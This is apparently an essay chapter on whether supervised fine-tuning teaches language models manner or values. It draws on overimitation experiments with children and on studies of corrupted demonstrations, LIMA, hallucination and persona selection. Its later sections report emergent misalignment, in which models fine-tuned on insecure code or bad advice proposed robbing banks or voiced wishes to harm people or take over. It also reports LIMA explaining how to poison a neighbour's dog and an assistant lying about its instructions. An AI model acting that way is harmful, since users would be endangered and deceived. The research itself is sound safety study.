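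Children also weigh this rule against other concerns. In a 2016 experiment by the same group, the useless action sometimes destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else. When it did, children copied it significantly less often and were less inclined to criticise others for leaving it out. They still copied it more when the experimenter had presented the activity as a convention rather than as a means to a result. An automatic causal belief would not depend on whether the action destroyed someone's property.

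These experiments show that children can treat a useless step as a norm, but naming an activity and demonstrating it with some ceremony strongly encourages them to do so. Nobody named the activity in Horner and Whiten's study. Keupp and colleagues accept that no single explanation covers every case. They also think the wish to affiliate and the sense of a norm overlap, since following a group's rules is one way to belong to it.

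If the normative explanation is right even some of the time, it complicates the distinction between manner and values. The knock belongs to manner because it is a surface feature of how the adult opened the box. But the child who objects to the puppet has learned that people ought to knock and applies this to someone else in a situation no adult demonstrated, which is close to having a small value. The child also lets this rule give way when someone's property is at stake. A habit that a model copies from demonstrations, such as admitting uncertainty before it answers, might likewise be a stock phrase or part of what the model treats as a proper answer, and counting how often the phrase appears would not show which.

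### Damaged demonstrations

Researchers working on SFT can damage thousands of demonstrations in a controlled way and see what the learner loses, which psychologists can't easily do with children. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. The learner was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through some post-training. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, supplied 4,618 correct solutions as demonstrations. Each contained long reasoning, with checks, dead ends and changes of plan, followed by a tidy final solution. The researchers altered the solutions in different ways, trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each version and averaged each copy's scores over four mathematics tests.

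| Demonstrations used for SFT | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All the digits replaced | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
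| Reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| Reasoning steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The model could learn from solutions full of wrong numbers, as long as some were right. Putting the steps in the wrong order removed the entire benefit of training. The smaller differences mean little, because one of the four tests, the AIME, has only 30 problems, and one more right answer there raises the average by almost a percentage point. But the gap between training on wrong answers (63.1%) and training on shuffled steps (56.1%) is fairly large.

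Li and colleagues sum this up as structure mattering more than content. They use "structure" to mean the logical order of the reasoning, in which a check follows the calculation it checks, rather than its manner. Surface features mattered much less. Before training, the model almost never used words such as "wait" or "alternatively". After training on the unaltered solutions, it used about 42 of them per answer on one of the easier tests and 261 on the AIME. Yet removing the sentences containing them from the demonstrations lowered its score by only 3.3 points.

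That looks rather like overimitation, though a model trained without the word "wait" may still stop and check its work using different words. The models trained on shuffled steps are a clearer case. More than 92% of their answers began with an expression like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Many of the shuffled demonstrations must have begun the same way, so the models were copying them faithfully.

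In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small base model with a billion parameters, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They inserted realistic errors into the solutions, such as a wrong operator or an invented number, and carried each error through the later steps. As they raised the share of corrupted solutions from none to all, average accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60% at every level of corruption.

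Misra and colleagues also tried examples with almost no mathematical content. Each had a question, one line of working and an answer, laid out in the required format. In the incorrect version, the question might be 655 + 115 and the answer 26. After SFT on eight of these, followed by reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%. Starting from the correct GSM8K solutions gave 60.7%, and reinforcement learning without any SFT gave 35.0%. They conclude that SFT mainly supplies form, and that the model finds the reasoning that works during reinforcement learning. They connect this conclusion with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches style and format.

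The 69.3% calls for caution. Eight *correct* examples of the same minimal kind led to only 60.9%, and since it is hard to see why wrong sums would teach more than right ones, the difference may be partly luck. The scoring also counted an answer only if it appeared after a particular marker, and the model that skipped SFT laid out its answers badly, so part of what the eight examples taught may have been where to write the answer. When the researchers allowed 32 attempts at each problem instead of two, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other starting points scored less than 10 points higher.

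The more important limitation for values is that reinforcement learning could repair bad arithmetic demonstrations only because a program could check the final number. Honesty has no comparable check, so later training may not repair demonstrations that taught only the form of honesty.

### The brake light

A learner can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrate this with a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, by predicting what she did from what she saw. Suppose she could see a dashboard light that comes on whenever she presses the brake. Braking lasts a while, so the light is already on at most moments when she is braking. The program can therefore predict her actions very well with the rule "brake if the light is on", while ignoring the pedestrian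 who made her brake.

The rule also does well on new recordings of the same driver, so ordinary testing will not expose it. It fails when the program drives, because the light then comes on only after the program brakes, and so the program never starts braking. A program that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to respond to the pedestrian instead, and would have driven better with less information. De Haan and his colleagues call this causal confusion. To fix it, they let the learner find out which cues matter by trying policies that rely on different cues or by asking the expert what she would do.

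Lyons and his colleagues attribute a different error to children, who, like the child with the feather, misjudge what the adult's action achieves. The driving program misidentifies what made the driver act, which is closer to the question of whether a model learns what its demonstrator cares about. A model makes a similar error if it refuses to help a novelist with a swindling scene because its demonstrations paired talk of swindling with refusals.

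SFT has something like a brake light. When a demonstrator declines a request, the response may open with "I'm sorry", and the model is trained to predict the rest with those words as context. The apology is an effect of the decision to refuse, but it predicts the refusal so well that the model may rely on it and rely less on the request. The parallel is only partial, because the model has only the prompt when it predicts the first word of the response. It has to find some cue there, though it might still use the wrong one.

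### Could the explanations apply to a model?

A fine-tuned model copies a useless step because the loss rewards it for every token of the demonstration, useful or not. It doesn't need to believe that the step works or want to please anyone. Affiliation is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for a model. A base model's training text describes many people who conform in order to be liked, and the model could play such a character, but SFT would make it copy the step anyway. The model might also form a false causal belief and treat the needless step as necessary if someone asked it to plan the task. That belief would be a result of the training, and the copying doesn't depend on it.

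The normative explanation is the most interesting of the three because it concerns what the learner does with the step afterwards. A model that has learned only a habit will add the step wherever the prompt resembles its training data. A model that has learned something like a norm should also detect when another assistant leaves the step out, and should drop the step when the user only wants a result or the step would do harm. Li and colleagues and Misra and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics, so their results can't show whether a model has learned a habit or a norm.

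The experiments with children suggest a way to test whether fine-tuned models copy useless steps. Researchers could take demonstrations of an ordinary task, such as answering customers' questions about deliveries, and add a harmless but useless step to each one. For example, the assistant could repeat the customer's address before giving the delivery date. A second copy of the model, trained on the same demonstrations without the step, would show how often the step appears anyway. The researchers could then ask the first model for the date alone, warn it against unnecessary steps, and give it a conversation in which repeating the address would reveal it to a stranger. As an equivalent of the puppet experiment, they could ask the model to grade another assistant's replies, some with the address and some without.

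If the model repeated the address every time, even to the stranger, it would have learned a worse habit than any the children showed when copying had a downside. If it withheld the address from the stranger but marked other assistants down for leaving it out, it would be behaving like the children who corrected the puppet. Even then, its concern for the customer's privacy would probably have come from earlier training, because these demonstrations would not have taught it.

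## The view that demonstrations teach only manner

In the delivery example, the assistant's concern for the customer's privacy would have come from earlier training. Some researchers think this is usually the case. They think a base model already has nearly everything an assistant needs when SFT begins, and the demonstrations only show it how an assistant talks.

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, by which they mean post-training in general, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write like a forum troll, a textbook or a patient adviser, and post-training gets it to write like the adviser.

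The hypothesis divides what a model learns into knowledge and capabilities, and format, but values fit neither category. The view that demonstrations teach only manner therefore requires a further assumption, that any conduct they seem to teach is either also format or was learned in pretraining. This is plausible, since a refusal in a demonstration is a string of words like any other, and a model could learn to refuse in the same way that it learns to use bullet points.

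### A thousand examples

If alignment is mostly a matter of style, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote or adapted the rest. The questions were varied, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

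Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with an OpenAI model trained using reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from another collection.

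The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 still won more often than not. Two smaller results may be better evidence for the hypothesis. When the researchers trained a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange, its ratings did not improve. LIMA's training set originally contained no multi-turn conversations, and adding 30 of them raised the share of excellent replies in long conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so LIMA must already have had most of the ability.

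### Which words change

Comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token is a more direct way to find out what post-training does. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each token of each answer, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

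Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. Many of these were words such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", which set the tone or organise the answer. The words that carried information, such as the name of a dog breed in an answer about dogs, were mostly the ones the base model would have chosen. The models in each pair differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

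Lin and colleagues then tried to replace fine-tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, gives the model a general instruction and three example answers. The examples are written in the style of a polished assistant and stay the same whatever the user asks. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts in the researchers' evaluation. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the base models must already have been able to give these answers.

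The percentages are less conclusive than they look because they give every token equal weight, as the SFT loss does. "Cannot" and "sorry" were also among the words that often changed. If the tuned model answers the used-car dealer with "I can't", the base model will probably predict the rest of the refusal quite well. The comparison will then show only two or three changed tokens, although those tokens determine whether the dealer gets his advert. Other researchers have also found that much of a tuned model's safety behaviour depends on the opening words of its reply.

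### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To check this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model was which rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

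However, training on ChatGPT's answers did not improve scores on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model's score fell from 17 to 10 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on tests of coding and general knowledge did not improve either.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the copy's. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was entirely wrong.

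Narrower imitation worked better. After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, the smaller model's score rose from 17 to 22 and the larger one's from 20 to 27. SFT can therefore improve accuracy on a task that the demonstrations cover closely. The broad imitation data had few such examples, and the models trained on it picked up how ChatGPT sounds.

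### Learning to sound sure

The copies' confidence may come partly from the training method. Suppose a demonstration asks where Benedict is located and answers "Hubbard County". The labeller knows this or has looked it up, so she is honest in stating it plainly. A model that didn't learn the fact in pretraining still lowers its loss by stating it just as plainly. It can memorise the fact, but the labeller's honest answer might also teach it to bluff by confidently naming a place whenever a question asks where something is.

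Several researchers, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that fine-tuning a language model on new facts encourages it to hallucinate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). To identify facts that were new to their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and took 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of facts with different proportions of unknown ones.

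The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions fell roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. The harm was greatest in a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

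The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a set where half the facts were unknown, a model trained on the original answers replied to every test question and got 43.0% right at its best. The model trained with the replacements answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Right answers therefore fell to about 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. So the same kind of training can teach a model to withhold answers, as long as the demonstrations match the model's knowledge rather than the labeller's.

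*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. They then taught it invented facts about subjects with either plausible names, such as a Greek city called Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The plausible names made the model forget facts about real places such as Milan, while the identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds should have done similar damage.

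Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them. This seems a good explanation of why a model starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly, which is all they measured. It doesn't rule out that a model learns to guess on questions it could never answer. In a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that their training data had paired with such questions. A model might also learn to guess only about names that look real, in which case the random identifiers would have hidden the effect.

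One of the remedies in the 2026 paper shows that a model can learn the form of its training examples while learning very little of their content. A language model has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which researchers think store many of its facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the required format but learned only 1% of the new facts, and it forgot very little.

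### What a hundred examples leave out

If post-training taught only style, a model should stop improving once it had the style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of up to 10,000 examples, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores kept rising as they added examples, roughly following a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor.

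Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the remaining wrong answers by whether the mistake was in formatting, reasoning or, in mathematics, arithmetic. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more data. The researchers take this as evidence that post-training improves reasoning, or at least teaches the model to apply the reasoning it has. The second possibility is compatible with a mild form of the hypothesis and fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model gains a lot from the logical order of worked solutions even when many of the numbers in them are wrong.

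Their other result casts doubt on the evidence for LIMA. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems, then had GPT-4o compare their answers to new mathematics problems, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA paper. GPT-4o rated the LIMA-trained copy's answers better 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24% of the time, even though the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% of the problems right and the other got 46.5%. On questions that took several steps, GPT-4o usually rated the more accurate copy higher. But a judge that can rate chatty wrong answers above correct ones is unlikely to distinguish an honest reply from one that only sounds honest.

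### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. Most of a language model's layers work on the text so far and end with a list of numbers, *h*, which represents the context. A final layer, the matrix *W*, turns *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues count as superficial whatever they can achieve by changing *W* alone, because that affects which word comes out but not how the model processes the context:

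$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They froze a Llama-2 base model and trained only the adjustment Δ*W*, so that the adjusted model's predictions would match those of the tuned version, Llama-2-chat. They then compared the base model, the adjusted model and Llama-2-chat.

| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Harmfulness score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
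| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.66 |
| Base model with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Fully tuned model | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |

Averaged over the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the new last layer accounted for 58% of the improvement in mathematics, 78% in truthfulness, and all of it in safety. It also accounted for nearly all of the difference between the base and tuned models in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, where they differed most.

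The new layer could not make the base model work carefully in the middle of an answer. In one problem, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model with the new layer set out the steps as a tuned model would, but gave the total as $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context, and conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

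The safety column is the most relevant to values, and it seems to favour the view that demonstrations teach only manner. But the test consisted of openly harmful requests, which a model can refuse by reacting to their vocabulary. It included no cases like the builder's letters, where the deception is hidden, or the novelist's scene, where the right response is to help.

### The length of the shortest program

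These disputes are partly about words, since the original hypothesis lacked precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace all three with a quantity of information.

Their definition starts with a task, which has possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring the outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program whose average score is at least δ. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would probably have to be very long, because it would need to contain a lot of English as well as arithmetic.

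The next step is to let the program use a pretrained model, with weights θ, at no cost in length. The complexity of task *T* is now

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\,\}$$

The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model can solve many tasks that no short program could solve without one.

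No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers wrote many programs and recorded each one's length and performance. Some put examples in the model's prompt, some fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples, and some stored adjustments to its weights. The length includes the program's script and its compressed data, but not the standard software libraries it calls. Each program's length is an upper limit on the length needed to reach its level of performance, because a shorter program might do as well.

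The pretrained models on their own solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Misra and colleagues also used. A program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), most of which was the script, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, about half a kilobyte raised a smaller model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The pretraining data for such models runs to terabytes.

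Some of the programs were long. The smallest model, SmolLM3, needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, though, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the drop in program length for mathematics.

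The definition removes some of the conflict with the earlier results. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, but a half-kilobyte program can still bring it to 72%, even if the last few points take a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to the last layer. Changing only that layer took longer programs and gave worse results than their other methods. But their definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because they set no limit on how long a "short" program can be. They recommend looking at the whole trade-off between length and performance.

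### Whether a small change is a shallow one

The argument that demonstrations teach only manner starts from how little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. A few examples, a few words or half a kilobyte is enough, so the argument concludes that the change must be slight. This inference is reasonable for knowledge, because nobody can fit the rules of French into half a kilobyte, but it doesn't hold for values.

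Suppose a programmer changes one character in a strong chess program, flipping a sign so that the program prefers the positions it used to avoid. The altered program has the same chess knowledge as before but plays to lose every game, even from positions that nobody has tested. By the definition used here, its values have changed completely, because it now has a stable preference for different outcomes. Changing one character was enough because the original program already had everything needed to carry out the new preference.

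SFT could work in a similar way if the base model already represents many outlooks, as it might after predicting the words of many different people. The demonstrations would then only have to select one. Twenty bits are enough to pick one item out of a million, so half a kilobyte could easily pick out an honest adviser's outlook, or only the adviser's phrasing. LIMA's thousand examples are compatible with both possibilities. Testing the model in situations unlike the examples would help show which one it learned.

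Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that the base model already has what it needs to refuse. The new last layer could use only the frozen layers' output, yet the model with this layer refused harmful requests and still attempted the mathematics problems. The frozen layers must therefore have already distinguished the two. They may have detected that a request was harmful, or only that it contained words like "bomb".

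Most measurements in these studies concern helpfulness, format, factual accuracy or reasoning. The few that bear on values are small or crude. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies produced less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, which shows that imitation transfers some kind of restraint. They describe this as inheriting ChatGPT's safety "style", though a toxicity score can't show whether the copies inherited only style.

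Zhou and colleagues included 13 demonstrations in LIMA's training data in which the assistant wholly or partly refuses a request and explains why. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, and it told someone who wanted to break up a colleague's relationship that this would be unethical. But it was more likely to respond unsafely when the bad intention was implicit. One user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. A model that cared about the dog, or about the neighbour, would have objected. However, 13 is a small number of examples, and a more capable model might have recognised the problem.

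When Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the LIMA examples, its harmfulness score rose from 0.66 to 0.84, so it had become more willing to help with harmful requests. The model may have learned from the examples to do whatever people ask, which is more than a manner of speaking. Some demonstrations showed an assistant refusing and explaining why, but almost all of the other 987 showed an assistant doing what someone had asked. The higher score therefore may not show that the model learned manner without values.

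## The view that a model infers the demonstrator's character

A base model may already represent many outlooks, and demonstrations may select one of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that this happens because each demonstration is evidence about the kind of character who would have written it. On this view, a model trained on a refusal learns how to phrase one and also becomes more like someone who would refuse.

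### Many characters, one Assistant

A base model has to predict what people write, and people write about their own and other people's aims. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model writes that David gives her a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The researchers call a character that a model can simulate a persona. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional villains and science fiction robots.

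Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies the model produces in conversations with users. According to the theory, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or values to the network that simulates the Assistant, but they think attributing them to the Assistant itself is as sensible as attributing them to David.

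They do not claim the idea is original. They credit Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both discussed it in 2022, and later work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and colleagues, Steven Byrnes, and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist.

Marks and colleagues use their version of this view to predict what a demonstration will teach. They ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. For example, if a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential, the developer could train it to say either that it doesn't know of any instructions or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. If demonstrations taught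 only manner, the choice would affect only the Assistant's phrasing.

### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule can make this more precise. Suppose a model is compatible with three kinds of Assistant before fine-tuning, and then trains on one demonstration in which the Assistant writes insecure code that nobody asked for.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Product | Probability after |
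|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.49 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.33 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the three, 0.049. The careful character was by far the most likely before the example, but it would do this so rarely that a single example makes the careless character the most likely. If each character's choices are independent from one program to the next, a second example of the same kind would raise the probability of the malicious character to 0.64 and reduce that of the careful one to less than 0.01.

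Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, and that all three characters would comply equally often. The code is then equally likely under each character, so the probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The model therefore learns nothing about the Assistant's character, even though it trains on the same code.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the theory. The training algorithm doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but according to the theory its result resembles a Bayesian update. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is nothing more than such an update.

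### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on matched data without the flaws did not. This broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples became known as emergent misalignment.

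Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer from one field, and graded the copies' replies to 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or unethical behaviour. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

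The comparison with correct answers shows that fine-tuning on car advice is not enough to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without demonstrations, by training a reasoning model through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model could not have copied a villain's outlook from the scores. The researchers suggest that training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

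The inferred character need not be bad. In another experiment, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give archaic names when asked for a bird species, and it began to act as though it lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that it would say the United States had 38 states. On this theory, the two behaviors are connected because someone who uses those bird names is more likely to have lived when the country had 38 states.

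### The bully in the school play

The worked example also implies that asking for the bad behaviour should remove its effect on the Assistant's character. Developers can do this by changing only the prompts in the training data. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues tested versions of this method in two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. When the prompt explicitly requests insecure code, a model trained on the same code no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

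This is some of the best evidence that a model learns more from a demonstration than its words, because the words of the response stay the same. But Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models had still learned the bad behaviour. They trained models on insecure code with a prompt saying the assistant was malicious and evil. The models behaved well under an ordinary prompt, but readily misbehaved when told "You are evil".

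The theory can explain that result, since the prompt asks for a different character. Another result from the same experiment is harder for it to explain: telling the models "You write secure code" also brought out some of the misalignment. Under the theory, that statement should be evidence of a conscientious character. The mention of writing code seems to have become a cue for the bad behaviour, much as the dashboard light became a cue for braking.

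Inoculation can also be explained without reference to character. If the prompt already makes a model likely to produce the bad response, the loss is low from the start and training has little to change. Wichers and colleagues tested the method on harmless traits by training a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have with neutral prompts, but hardly briefer than before. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the less of that trait the model tended to show by default afterward. This fits the simpler explanation, and the method worked on brevity, which is a matter of manner. The two explanations may describe the same process at different levels, but if so, the success of inoculation doesn't favour the one about character.

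### Looking for the characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character learned in pretraining, researchers should find a trace of that character in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad data and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then raised or lowered the activity of these features, a technique called steering, to see which ones affected behaviour.

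The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In pretraining documents, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it made the misaligned copies behave better. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the copies had given any misaligned answers in the tests.

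Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm. This fits the theory, since absurdly wrong advice is more likely to be a joke than subtly wrong advice. The copies trained on obviously wrong answers showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers, than those trained on subtly wrong ones. The comparison used only one training run per dataset.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They show that moving the activations along one of these directions produces the trait. Training data, prompt instructions and prompt examples all shift a model along the same directions. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training on demonstrations affects the Assistant's character in much the same way as describing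 the character in a prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these directions in OLMo-3, an open model, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from that stage could still steer the model after post-training.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the Assistant stands among other characters. They told three open models to play each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had them answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for every role, did the same for the model's ordinary replies, and defined an axis as the difference:

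$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, and the bar means an average. Consultants, reviewers and analysts are near the Assistant's end of the axis, and ghosts, bards and hermits are at the other. In all three models, this axis was close to the main one along which the roles differed.

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training had created the axis by taking it from the tuned versions of two models and using it to steer the corresponding base models. When the base models completed sentences such as "My job is to", steering made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to inherit a good deal from helpful people in the pretraining text.

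The same study found that a model can easily leave this character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when discussing coding but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In a separate test, one model tended to be more likely to answer harmful questions the further an assigned role had moved it from the Assistant. The role itself also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

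This matters for whether the Assistant has values, because values have to be stable. A model that is honest about invoices but encourages a lonely user's delusions after an hour of conversation has not kept the same disposition. Post-training by itself had held the character in place only loosely, but Lu and colleagues could partly stabilise the models by setting a minimum position on the axis and moving the activations back whenever they fell below it. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a bad character, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

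### A child's view of the adult

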